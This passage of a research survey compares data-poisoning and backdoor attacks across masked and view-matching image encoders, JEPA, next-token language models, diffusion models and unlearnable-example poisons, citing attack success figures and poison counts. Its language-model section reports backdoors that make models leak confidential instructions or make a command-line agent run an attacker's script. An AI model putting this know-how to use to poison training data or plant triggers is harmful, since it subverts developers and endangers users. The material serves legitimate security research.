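Suppose the visible squares of a picture fit an aeroplane and a ship equally well. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a hidden square is sky at 0.8 if the picture shows an aeroplane and sea at 0.4 if it shows a ship. Without a trigger, the best prediction is 0.6, which has a squared error of 0.04. If a trigger appears only on aeroplanes, the model can predict 0.8 when the trigger is present and make no error. If the visible squares already make an aeroplane 95% likely, the best prediction without the trigger is 0.78. Its squared error for a real aeroplane is 0.0004, so the trigger removes only a hundredth as much error as before.

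Masked reconstruction does not use a second view. For a backdoor to form, the trigger must help predict the hidden content, and a poisoner can arrange this by adding the trigger only to images of one class, such as aeroplanes. Backdoors therefore do not always need an objective that pulls two views together, even if that account describes BYOL and MoCo well.

The calculation also suggests that masking has two opposing effects on an attack. It hides most of the trigger, but it also hides most of the aeroplane, which leaves more for the model to predict from whatever part of the trigger is still visible. This could partly explain why MAE was easier to poison than CAE. If so, hiding less of each picture would weaken some of these attacks, which is the opposite of what Shen and colleagues' explanation implies.

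The visible parts of a trigger also help the encoder predict its hidden parts. When the encoder sees a few squares of a single patch, it can use them most directly to fill in the rest of that patch, a local task that requires no connection with aeroplanes. With nine copies, a piece of the pattern in one corner helps predict pixels in the opposite corner, so the encoder benefits from representing the trigger as a property of the whole picture, which a linear classifier can then pick up. This would explain why the number of triggers mattered so much and why their location made little difference. Three patches were enough for 96.0% on CIFAR-10. On STL-10, a single patch gave 28.9% at a random place, 26.9% on the aeroplane and 26.7% in the centre.

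This account is a hypothesis. To test whether the effect comes from repeating the trigger or just from the area covered, an experimenter could compare pasting nine copies of one pattern onto each poisoned picture with pasting nine different patterns. Both cover the same area, but only the copies let the model predict a hidden trigger from a visible one.

### Do masked models really avoid matching views?

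MAE's loss never compares two representations, so the premise that masked models don't pull views together is true of the formula. Its effect on the network is less clear. Over many epochs, MAE sees the same picture under many masks, and two independent masks both hide a given square with probability $0.75^2\approx0.56$. If $\hat x_p$ and $\hat x_p'$ are the guesses made from the two sets of visible squares, then

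$$\|\hat x_p-\hat x_p'\|\le\|\hat x_p-x_p\|+\|x_p-\hat x_p'\|$$

Both terms on the right are reconstruction errors, so training that makes them small also makes the two guesses agree. The two maskings therefore act a little like two views.

This agreement is between the pixels the decoder outputs. The encoder can still give the two maskings quite different vectors, as long as the decoder can recover the same pixels from both. In SimCLR or BYOL, the vectors themselves have to agree after passing through small networks. The link between trigger and class should therefore form less directly in MAE, which fits the evidence that MAE resists a single trigger patch but is not immune.

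The nine-patch attack is a case of method transfer from view matching to MAE, since the redesigned poison still works by making the trigger occur only with its class. The single-patch attack shows weak same-data transfer at best. No one appears to have trained a view-matching model on the nine-patch files. That poison might well work on both families, because almost any crop would contain part of the pattern, but it would be obvious to anyone who looked at the images.

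### Shapes, textures and the choice of trigger

Masked and view-matching models also learn different things from clean pictures, which may affect the kinds of trigger they pick up. *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2023) compared vision transformers of the same size trained on ImageNet. The comparison was mainly between MoCo v3, a view-matching model, and SimMIM, a masked model related to MAE. A vision transformer turns each square of the picture into a vector and updates it by attention, a weighted average over the other squares.

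Park and colleagues found that in MoCo's later layers, attention reached across the whole image, and all patches attended to much the same thing, usually the outline of the main object. In SimMIM, each patch attended mostly to its neighbourhood. DINO and SimCLR had attention patterns similar to MoCo's, and MAE's were similar to SimMIM's. MoCo's representations contained more low-frequency information, such as overall shape, while SimMIM's contained more high-frequency information, such as fine texture. SimMIM lost more accuracy than MoCo when the researchers replaced the images' textures or added high-frequency noise.

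The difference in attention most directly affects patch triggers. If a square's vector mainly reflects its neighbourhood, a single trigger alters the vectors of the sixteen or so squares it touches, or 8% of the picture, and few others. The output of a classifier that averages over squares would then hardly change. In a view-matching model, one detected patch can influence every square. This would be another reason why MAE needs many copies of the trigger, and it applies to the test picture as much as to the training data. One could check this by poisoning MAE with nine patches and testing with one.

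The frequency results suggest that masked models might be especially vulnerable to a faint, repeating pattern like the one used in the CTRL attack. MAE's standard recipe also leaves out blur and colour changes. Neither Saha and colleagues nor Shen and colleagues tested such a trigger on a masked model.

Two things weaken this prediction, however. MAE's loss is a squared error, so leaving out a pattern that changes pixels by 0.02 adds only 0.0004 per pixel to the loss, while leaving out a patch that changes them by 0.5 adds 0.25, or 625 times as much. The encoder may therefore not learn a faint pattern well. Moreover, Park and colleagues measured how strongly noise disturbs a clean model, and a disturbed model can make many kinds of mistakes, whereas a backdoor needs mistakes that favour the target class, which RotNet's did not.

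In their experiments, view-matching models did better with a linear classifier, and masked models did better after full fine-tuning. In SimMIM, the vectors most useful to a linear classifier came from the middle of the network, because the last layers act as a decoder. MAE has a separate decoder, so this affects it less. Testing a masked model for backdoors only with a linear classifier on its last layer may therefore miss a trigger that earlier layers represent clearly.

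### JEPA

I-JEPA predicts the vectors of hidden blocks, so it falls between MAE and the view-matching models. *Human-JEPA* (2026) describes the approach as avoiding both the augmented pairs of contrastive learning and the low-level biases of pixel reconstruction. One might infer from this description that JEPA avoids the attacks that target either method.

JEPA learns to predict one part of a picture from another. If the visible block contains a trigger and the hidden block contains part of a Rottweiler, the loss falls when the trigger helps to predict the Rottweiler's vectors. CorruptEncoder tries to create the same situation with two crops. The association between trigger and Rottweiler may be looser in JEPA, because a predictor sits between the two sets of vectors and the encoder only has to keep the information that the predictor needs.

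JEPA's treatment of the hidden part could protect it against some triggers. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) notes that a JEPA discards detail that is unpredictable in principle. A single patch at a random place is such a detail, because its position can't be predicted from the rest of the picture. The target encoder can make the hidden vectors easier to predict by leaving the patch out. Leaving out a trigger that repeats across the picture wouldn't help in the same way, because that trigger is predictable from any part of the picture. If this reasoning is right, I-JEPA should resist one patch and be more vulnerable to nine, as MAE was, but no one seems to have tested either case.

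In fact, no published study appears to have poisoned the pretraining data of I-JEPA or of V-JEPA, its version for video. The nearest work gives the attacker control of the weights. Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026), in *When the World Lies*, planted a backdoor in LeWorldModel, a small JEPA that predicts how a scene will change after an action. A planner uses these predictions to choose what a robot does. The attacker trains the model with an additional loss that imitates the planner's search, so that a visual trigger makes the planner prefer an action of the attacker's choice. The additional loss does the work that poisoned pictures would have to do on their own. (An attacker may not need a backdoor at all: in *Spoofing the Latent State* (2026), an imperceptible change to one input image cut LeWorldModel's success on a task from 87% to 32%.)

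### DINO and its successors

DINO matches views, and its attention resembles MoCo's, so attacks on view-matching models should in principle carry over to it. DINOv2 adds a loss on masked patches, but this is no reason to expect protection, because it keeps DINO's view-matching loss. Park and colleagues trained a model on a weighted sum of MoCo's and SimMIM's losses and found that its early layers behaved like those of a masked model and its late layers like those of a view-matching model. If the same is true of DINOv2, an association learned through view matching could be stored in the late layers, which most users build on.

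Again, there is no direct evidence, since no published study appears to have trained DINOv2 on poisoned data. In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) instead attacked the released DINOv2 weights. They trained the encoder on labelled pictures with a trigger, using a supervised loss rather than DINOv2's own objective, and then suppressed the backdoor. It returned when a victim fine-tuned the encoder on clean data. The fine-tuned model classified about 40% of pictures from other classes as the target class when they contained the trigger, for both tissue slides and aerial photographs. None of this work covers DINOv3, the next version.

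The gap matters because defenders already rely on these encoders. In *The Platonic Defense*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) look for backdoors by comparing a suspect encoder's vector for an image with the vectors that trusted encoders, such as DINOv2 and CLIP, produce for the same image. If the vectors don't fit together, the image probably carries a trigger. The check is sensible when an attacker has tampered with a single published encoder, because he can't alter the trusted ones. But several developers may collect the same poisoned images from the web. If those images gave the suspect encoder and DINOv2 the same false association, their vectors for a triggered image might still fit together, and the check would miss the trigger.

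## Next-token and diffusion training

An attacker who supplies text can write the trigger followed by the response they want, but one who can supply only images must put the trigger and the target class in the same image and rely on the training program's crops or masks to connect them.

### What a poisoned document trains

Suppose a planted web page contains some ordinary text $d$, then a trigger $s$, then a response $r_1,\dots,r_m$. Its share of the next-token loss includes

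$$-\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log P_\theta(r_j\mid d,s,r_1,\dots,r_{j-1})$$

and training lowers these terms by making the response more probable after the trigger. An attacker with full control of the training program could hardly choose a better loss for this purpose. A false caption does something similar in CLIP, but each pair supplies only two right answers, one for the image and one for the caption. A response of 500 tokens supplies 500. An unlabelled picture supplies no answer that names a class or a behaviour.

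Part of the CLIP attack's method carries over to language models. In both cases the attacker chooses which two things to link, and it helps to keep that link fixed while varying everything around it. Carlini and Terzis attached many captions to one photograph, and attackers of language models place one trigger and one kind of response in many different texts. The rest of the method does not carry over, because the CLIP attack only has to move an image's vector. Accurate captions have already trained the text encoder to represent "basketball", and the image is classified by comparing its vector with the user's list of class phrases. A language model has no second encoder or list of phrases, so it has to produce the response itself, often after its developers have trained it further on a chat format that the attacker never saw. The poisoned data doesn't transfer either, because without the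 pictures CLIP's poisoned captions are ordinary sentences about basketball.

### Pretraining on poisoned text

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poison in the form of invented conversations. They then turned the models into chatbots with clean data, first by supervised fine-tuning (imitating good answers) and then by direct preference optimisation, or DPO (learning to favour the better of two answers).

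Three of their four attacks survived both stages. In one, a trigger made the model answer in gibberish on up to 100% of triggered prompts. In another, a trigger made the model repeat its confidential instructions. The third used no trigger and shifted the model's preference between two products or two factual claims. The fourth, meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, failed. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent rise in unsafe answers, but the trigger often made the replies incoherent, so the models had evidently learned to respond to it, though not in the way the attacker wanted.

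The gibberish attack also persisted when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned. But every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the number of poisoned documents and their share of the data always changed together, and the experiment can't show which of the two mattered.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated the number of poisoned documents from their share of the training data. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for compute-efficient training, so the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Each model's data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each containing normal text, then a trigger, then random tokens. With three runs per setting and some extra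 dataset sizes, they trained 72 models.

An attack counted as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of a model's output by more than 50. Perplexity is higher when a text is less probable. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 in models of every size, but with 100 documents the attack failed.

In the main runs, larger models also trained on more clean text. The extra text might have diluted the poison while the larger models learned more from each example, so the two effects could have cancelled out. Souly and colleagues partly addressed this by also training the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text. The attack worked about equally well, which suggests that dilution is weak over this fourfold range.

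They found the same pattern with a second behaviour, switching from English to German. They resumed training a half-trained 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model and varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on. The attack needed more examples when many fell into the same batch, perhaps because the model must take a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data.

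### What a constant count does to percentages

Those 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. A percentage threshold that was right for one of these models would be wrong by a factor of 22 for the other. The difference grows with the dataset. For a model trained on a trillion tokens, the 0.1% poisoning rate of Zhang and colleagues means a billion poisoned tokens, about 2,400 times as many as in the 250 documents. An attacker could plausibly get 250 documents into a training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimate that an automated attempt to comment on a random web page has about a 0.13% chance of reaching a training set, because only 3.4% of pages have comments and about 4% of the comments posted there would survive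 text extraction and filtering. The attacker would therefore need roughly 190,000 attempts. A constant count also makes partial filtering less useful, since removing 90% of 5,000 poisoned documents still leaves 500.

However, the largest dataset in these experiments had 260 billion tokens, and many models now train on trillions. Carlini and Terzis found that a small fixed number of poisoned pairs had less effect on CLIP once the dataset grew large enough.

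A simple calculation suggests when the count should matter and when the share should. Imagine a model that can fit every context separately. If $n(c)$ is the number of times that context $c$ occurs in the training data, and $n(c,y)$ the number of times that token $y$ follows it, the next-token loss is lowest at

$$P(y\mid c)=\frac{n(c,y)}{n(c)}$$

If a trigger occurs only in poisoned documents, adding clean text doesn't change how many documents contain the trigger or what share of them are poisoned. Clean text does dilute false claims about an ordinary subject. Forty false statements alongside 400 true ones make up 9% of what the model reads on the question, but alongside 4,000 true ones they make up only 1%.

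Unlike lookup tables, real networks need repeated exposure to learn a rare pattern, which would explain why 100 documents failed. Later training can also overwrite the pattern. When Souly and colleagues continued training the Pythia models on clean text alone, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened.

Graf and colleagues' experiments test the second half of the calculation, because their poison has no trigger. They pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text containing invented comments that favour, for example, Citroën over Renault, and measured how often the models gave a higher probability to statements favouring the same brand. They varied the poisoned share of the text, but because they trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, the number of poisoned tokens can be calculated from the share and the model size. The table places runs with similar numbers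 of poisoned tokens next to each other.

| Model | Poisoned share | Poisoned tokens | Rise in preference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | 11.2 |
| 150 million | 0.01% | 600,000 | 16.0 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 |

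The count predicts the effect fairly well even here, where the calculation implies that clean text should dilute it. Perhaps the dilution was weak because ordinary text hardly pushed the models towards either brand. The clean models favoured the attacker's brand 51% to 57% of the time. The larger models may also have learned more from each comment. Each score is based on only 20 test items per pair of brands, so differences of a few points mean little.

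For general damage to a model, the share is still the natural measure. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share $\varepsilon$ of the training tokens and found that perplexity on clean text rose by a fraction of roughly $C\varepsilon^a$. They treat training as minimising

$$L_\varepsilon=(1-\varepsilon)L_{\text{clean}}+\varepsilon L_{\text{poison}}$$

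and prove that if both losses are smooth around a well-defined clean optimum, $a$ should be 2, so that halving the poison quarters the damage. The measured exponents were not whole numbers and changed with model size and training time. Halder and colleagues attribute this to rare but informative examples in the data. The same formula is consistent with a constant count for backdoors, because in a context that only the poison contains, the clean loss has no influence on the best prediction.

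### Harder behaviours

Gibberish is an easy goal for an attacker because almost any improbable output counts as success. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make a command-line agent download and run the attacker's script whenever a trigger appeared. They pretrained three models on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1% poison, and then applied supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, all with clean data. One trigger was a rare string of symbols, and the other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which could appear in a user's own request. The table shows how often the finished agents issued the malicious command.

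| Model | File path, at least once in 32 tries | File path, single try | Rare string, at least once in 32 tries | Rare string, single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Models trained without poison never issued the command. All three sizes saw the same text and poison, so the rise down each column comes from model size alone. This supports the idea that larger models learn more from each poisoned example. However, individual runs varied widely around the averages. With the file path as trigger, the three 1.7-billion-parameter runs ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

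These figures come from documents that state the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software update. Hu and colleagues also tried invented conversations in which the trigger appears and the assistant replies with the command, the link that next-token loss trains most directly. With the 4-billion-parameter model and the file-path trigger, the conversations succeeded only 3.2% of the time, compared with 92.7% for the prose. The researchers suggest that clean chat training overwrites a habit of replying more easily than a belief about what a situation requires. A poisoned document can therefore work without showing the response as an assistant's reply, and captions and pictures have no obvious equivalent.

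For this behaviour, poisoning with 250 documents had no effect in any of five runs at three model sizes. With the rare string, 2,500 documents gave the 4-billion-parameter model a success rate of 1.4% in 32 tries. Document counts are also hard to compare between studies, because Hu and colleagues' documents averaged about 200 tokens and Souly and colleagues' about 1,680. At those lengths, 2,500 of Hu and colleagues' documents hold only slightly more text than 250 of Souly and colleagues'. These experiments also don't confirm that the number of documents needed stays constant across model sizes at higher doses. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, success was 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% in the three models from smallest to largest, with more clean text for each larger model. These were single runs, and the differences are too erratic to show a trend.

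In Graf and colleagues' experiment with 0.1% poison, the largest model kept less of the poison's effect than the smallest. Fine-tuning on clean chats reduced the shift in brand preference from 19.0 to 2.6 points in the largest model and from 18.6 to 7.4 in the smallest. The study in which larger models kept more of the effect tested a different behaviour and used different poison and later training, so it isn't clear why the two trends run in opposite directions.

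All of these models except the half-trained Pythia learned the poison during pretraining. Other evidence comes from fine-tuning finished models. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that carry a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, even when they raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs meant to make a 4-billion-parameter model issue hidden commands to its tools. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, and success was common only with about 1,000 or more. Even when 750 examples made up 49% of the data, they did not reliably work. In fine-tuning too, the number of poisoned examples seems to matter more than their share of the data, but the number required depends heavily on the behaviour.

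Findings about backdoors planted by fine-tuning may not apply to those learned in pretraining. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) reports that clean reinforcement learning can strengthen a dormant backdoor planted by fine-tuning, and treats the training stage at which the attacker plants it as an implementation detail. But in Hu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model, which learned the backdoor in pretraining, reinforcement learning changed the attack success rate only from 91.3% to 92.7% with one trigger and from 13.8% to 10.5% with the other.

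### Do image objectives show the same pattern?

CLIP does, over most of the range that Carlini and Terzis tested. *ToxicTextCLIP* also reports that success rises steeply with the number of poisoned samples and then levels off, at about 35 samples per target image for targeted poisoning. But it varied the number of samples within datasets of fixed size, so its results can't show whether success depends on the number of poisoned samples or on their share of the dataset.

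For image-only objectives, the evidence is limited and points the other way. In Saha and colleagues' experiments with MoCo v2, the same number of poisoned images did far less damage in the full ImageNet than in a dataset a tenth the size, though the larger dataset's finer classes explain part of the drop. A fair test would add images of the same classes and keep the number of poisoned ones fixed. No one appears to have run this test on a view-matching model or on MAE.

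There is some reason to expect poisoning to affect next-token models and image encoders differently. If a trigger is absent from clean text, the model has only one continuation to learn for it. Image encoders have no set output to learn for a patch, even if it is absent from clean pictures. The encoder associates the patch with Rottweilers only if doing so helps it match views or fill in missing pixels, and how much it helps depends on the clean pictures.

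### Masked language models

BERT, Google's language model of 2018, trained by filling in hidden words from the text on both sides. With $M$ the set of hidden positions, the loss is

$$-\sum_{i\in M}\log P_\theta(x_i\mid \text{all tokens not in }M)$$

A data supplier again writes both the context and the answer, so a document with a trigger and a response should teach both BERT and a next-token model to link the two. BERT learns the link more weakly because it hides about 15% of the tokens at a time, whereas in next-token training every token of the response contributes to the loss in every pass. A trigger placed after the response can help BERT fill in the response, but it can't help a next-token model, which predicts each token only from the ones before it.

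The attacks also have different aims. Developers mostly use BERT as an encoder for classifiers, so an attacker wants the trigger to distort the representation rather than start a particular piece of text. Graf and colleagues cite BadPre, a 2021 attack on pretrained language models, as showing that a backdoor can carry over to downstream tasks, but in that case the backdoor persists within one encoder. The weights of a BERT-style model can't simply be loaded into a next-token model, or vice versa, and no published study appears to have trained both on the same poisoned text, so it is unknown whether such backdoors carry over between them.

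### False pairs in text-to-image training

A text-to-image diffusion model receives the caption $c$ as an extra input while it learns to remove noise:

$$\mathbb E\,\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\big\|^2$$

Here $x_t$ is the noisy image. If the caption mentions a dog and the image shows a cat, training teaches the network to recover a cat from the noise when the caption contains "dog". When a user later asks for a dog, the model starts from pure noise and the caption steers each step towards a cat. Yang, He and colleagues attacked CLIP with the same kind of poison, pairing captions about sheep with images of aeroplanes, so one poisoned dataset could plausibly harm both kinds of model.

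*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) tested data poisoning on a diffusion model trained from scratch on a million image-caption pairs from Conceptual Captions. The attack targeted 121 concepts (objects and styles). With 500 mismatched pairs per concept, 77% of the images generated for a targeted concept showed something else according to a CLIP classifier, and 82% according to human judges. With 1,000 pairs per concept, or 0.1% of the data, these rates rose to 92% and 98%. For clean models, the rate measured by the classifier was below 8%.

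These rates are higher than the poison's share of the data would suggest. On average, 2,260 clean pairs were related to each concept, so after 500 poisoned pairs were added, a model that reproduced the proportions in its data would draw the wrong thing about 18% of the time. Shan and colleagues argue that clean pictures of a concept vary so much that their effects on the network partly cancel, while the poisoned pairs all change it in the same direction. The way success was measured probably also widens the gap. The 2,260 pairs include captions about related things, so fewer of them name the concept itself, and the success rate counts any image that fails to show the concept, including a malformed one.

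Nightshade itself is subtler. It slightly changes correctly captioned pictures of dogs so that the diffusion model's own image encoder represents them as cats. About 100 such pictures were enough for a strong effect. When Shan and colleagues added clean data about the attacked concept, the number of poisoned pictures needed for 90% success grew in proportion, to about 2% of the clean pictures on average. This proportional growth, unlike a constant count, is what the calculation for language models predicts when the attacked word is already common in clean data. The relevant share is that of poisoned pictures among the data about the concept, which can be high even when they are a tiny share of the whole dataset.

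Nightshade also gives a rare hint about transfer between objectives. Poisoned pictures made with one diffusion model succeeded 72% to 90% of the time against another, but they had little effect on a model that scores how well images and captions match. That model flagged 89% of the crude mismatches but only 47% of the Nightshade pictures. Shan and colleagues suggest that matching captions relies on broad content and reconstruction on fine detail. If they are right, training CLIP on Nightshade pictures would do much less harm than training a diffusion model on them, although nobody seems to have tested this.

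Results on larger models come from continued training. Shan and colleagues updated Stable Diffusion V2, Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd with 100,000 new pairs, and the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time when 1,000 of those pairs were crude mismatches. The models had already trained on an average of 986,000 clean pictures related to each concept, but those pictures were not mixed with the poison. If the 2% rule held at that scale, poisoning the original pretraining would take about 20,000 Nightshade pictures per concept. Most other work also starts from a finished model. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) describes poisoning attacks on text-to-image models as mainly limited to fine-tuning. The starting model can matter a good deal. In *Backdoors in Conditional Diffusion* (2025), a backdoor for producing explicit images worked within ten passes in Stable Diffusion v1.5 but needed more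 training and more poison in v2.

### Triggers in the prompt and in the noise

Nightshade has no trigger and corrupts the images generated from an ordinary word for every user, while a backdoor changes the output only when a trigger is present. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning* (2023) describes triggers in the prompt that add a patch to the generated image, replace one object with another or change the style. Shan and colleagues note that earlier backdoors of this kind assumed an attacker who could alter the training loss or the denoising steps as well as the data.

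A diffusion model without captions has no prompt in which to hide a trigger, but it does have the noise from which it starts. *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (2022) introduced BadDiffusion, which uses that. For poisoned examples, the training program mixes the attacker's target image $x_0'$ with noise and with a picture $r$ that carries the trigger:

$$x_t'=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0'+\big(1-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\big)\,r+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

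As the noise level rises, $r$ gradually replaces the target until only $r$ and noise remain. The network learns to reverse this process. It generates a normal picture from plain noise, but generates the target when the trigger is added to the noise. *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (2024) describes a related attack, TrojDiff, that can use a whole image as the trigger.

*Backdoor Sentinel* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) classes both attacks as data poisoning, but they also change how the victim's program draws the noise and mixes it with the image, which someone who only uploads pictures could not do. *PureDiffusion* (2024) likewise describes these attacks as poisoning 5–20% of the data and using a special backdoor loss. The attacks show that a diffusion model can hold such a backdoor, but not that it would learn one from altered images through ordinary denoising.

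*From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls* (2023) instead changes only the training data, not the training process, as the earliest backdoors for image classifiers did. It reports "trigger amplification", in which the trigger appears in a larger share of a poisoned model's generated images than of its training images. The attacker can change what the model tends to generate but can't activate the backdoor through the input noise. Making this change again requires captions that pair a prompt with the wrong images.

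## Poisons that make data useless for learning

Availability poisoning is meant to make a model perform badly on every input, not only on those with a trigger. The poisoner changes most or all of the training images, but too slightly for people to notice. Often the poisoner is the images' owner, who wants to prevent unauthorised training on them.

### How a shortcut replaces the content

Most of these poisons began as attacks on supervised classifiers. A common kind, error-minimising noise, adds a small change $\delta_i$ to each image $x_i$ with label $y_i$ by solving

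$$\min_\theta\;\min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\sum_i \mathcal L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

The poisoner alternates between training a stand-in classifier $f_\theta$ and adjusting the noise to lower that classifier's loss. In the image experiments below, $\epsilon$ is usually 8/255, so no colour value changes by more than 8 on a 0–255 scale. The noise almost reveals the label, so it works as a shortcut, much as colour histograms did for SimCLR. The victim model's loss falls quickly, which leaves little error from which to learn what a horse looks like.

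The shortcut can be very simple. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (2021) found that a logistic regression given only the noise from four such attacks could classify it with more than 90% training accuracy. Artificial noise designed to be just as easy to classify also worked as a poison.

### Why noise tied to labels can miss a view-matching learner

In *Transferable Unlearnable Examples*, Ren, Xu and colleagues (2022) added error-minimising noise to CIFAR-10 and trained a supervised model and a SimCLR model on the same files. The supervised model's accuracy fell from 93.8% to 14.7%. SimCLR's accuracy, measured with a linear classifier, went from 90.0% to 89.8%.

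SimCLR trains without labels to match each view of a picture with the other view of the same picture, so a pattern that marks the class helps only partly. A batch of 512 pictures from ten classes gives 1,024 views. A model that could read only the class would narrow the candidates for a view's match from 1,023 to about 101. If it gave all views of a class the same vector, its loss would be at least $\ln 101\approx4.6$, and to go lower it would have to learn something about the individual picture.

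This can't be the whole reason, because supervised error-minimising noise also leaves BYOL unharmed. BYOL has no negatives, so any pattern present in both views should help it match them. The other obstacle is augmentation. Supervised training mostly shifts and flips the images, while view-matching training also recolours them and turns some grey, which can wipe out a faint coloured pattern.

Wang, Zhu and Gao (2024), in *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously*, ran an experiment that distinguishes between the two explanations. They kept the supervised loss and its labels, but made the noise using the kinds of augmentation that SimCLR uses. SimCLR's accuracy on the poisoned CIFAR-10 was 83.5% when the noise was made without the stronger augmentations and 52.4% when it was made with them. Strengthening only the greyscale step lowered accuracy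 to 58.7%. Noise tied to labels can therefore harm a view-matching learner if it survives the augmentations.

The size of that harm depends on which images are used to train the linear classifier. Wang, Zhu and Gao trained both the encoder and the classifier on poisoned images. When they trained the classifier on clean images instead, poisons made with a supervised loss did much less damage, so the encoder had evidently kept useful features that the poisoned classifier didn't use. They argue that someone who scrapes protected data has no clean copies, but a linear classifier needs few labelled images, and these can come from elsewhere.

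### Poisoning the contrastive loss

He, Zha and Katabi (2022), in *Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks on Unsupervised Contrastive Learning*, put the victim's own loss in place of the supervised one:

$$\min_\theta\;\min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\mathcal L_{\text{CL}}\big(f_\theta;\{x_i+\delta_i\}\big)$$

They computed the gradient through the random augmentations so that the noise would survive them. For MoCo and BYOL, they also computed it through the slowly updated second encoder, which receives no gradient in ordinary training. This made the poison much stronger against MoCo, whose accuracy fell to 55.1%, compared with 74.8% when the gradient skipped the second encoder.

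The resulting noise makes two views of a picture easy to match. In a poisoned SimCLR encoder, two views of a poisoned image had nearly identical vectors, while two views of a clean image could be far apart. The encoder had learned to match the noise instead of the pictures. A linear classifier trained on clean CIFAR-10 images reached 44.9% accuracy with this encoder and 91.8% with an unpoisoned one. On STL-10, a different dataset, accuracy fell from 78.2% to 43.1%. The damage was smaller on ImageNet-100, where SimCLR's accuracy fell from 69.3% to 48.2%. Random noise of the same strength lowered accuracy by only one or two points on either pretraining dataset.

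He, Zha and Katabi then trained victim models with objectives other than the one used to make the poison. The table gives accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images, so lower figures mean a stronger poison. "Per image" noise differs for each image, and "per class" noise is the same for every image in a class.

| Poison made with | Supervised victim | SimCLR victim | MoCo v2 victim | BYOL victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
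| No poison | not given | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.2% |
| Supervised, error-minimising | 19.9% | 91.3% | 90.9% | 91.6% |
| Supervised, adversarial | 8.7% | 81.5% | 80.3% | 78.6% |
| SimCLR, per image | not given | 44.9% | 82.0% | 85.4% |
| MoCo v2, per image | not given | 54.9% | 55.1% | 71.1% |
| BYOL, per image | not given | 65.1% | 64.2% | 59.6% |
| SimCLR, per class | 10.2% | 68.0% | 68.4% | 67.2% |
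| MoCo v2, per class | 10.0% | 60.9% | 61.9% | 59.5% |
| BYOL, per class | 10.1% | 60.7% | 61.8% | 56.9% |

Poisons transfer between view-matching objectives trained on the same data, but not equally in both directions. Per-image noise made with MoCo harms SimCLR as much as MoCo, while noise made with SimCLR lowers MoCo's accuracy by only about ten points. He, Zha and Katabi attribute this to the second encoder in MoCo and BYOL, where the noise has to make two views agree through two different networks.

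Whether the victim has a slowly updated encoder seems to predict transfer better than the formula of its loss. MoCo's loss is closer to SimCLR's because both use negatives, which SimSiam lacks. But SimSiam, like SimCLR, uses one network for both views, while MoCo and BYOL pair the main network with a slowly updated copy. When Wang, Zhu and Gao trained on images with per-image noise made with SimCLR, accuracy fell to 29.2% for SimSiam but only to 69.3% for MoCo and 79.5% for BYOL. *Transferable Availability Poisoning Attacks* (Liu, Backes and Zhang, 2023) found the same order.

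Per-class noise transfers more evenly than per-image noise and also ruins supervised training, because it identifies the label. It is weaker than per-image noise against SimCLR, which may be because SimCLR must still tell apart images that share the same class pattern. BYOL doesn't need to tell individual images apart, and its accuracy was slightly lower with per-class noise. However, the poisoner needs labels to make per-class noise, and it is easy to counter. Adding random noise during SimCLR training raised accuracy from about 68% back to 90.3%.

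Per-image contrastive noise generally does little harm to supervised training. Ren and colleagues measured 92.9% accuracy for a supervised model trained on such data, and Liu, Backes and Zhang measured between 93.5% and 93.8%. Wang, Zhu and Gao got 94.5% with noise generated using SimCLR or MoCo but 11.0% with noise generated using BYOL. The 11.0% result is so close to the per-class results that Wang and colleagues may have used per-class noise in the BYOL test by mistake.

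### One poison for several objectives

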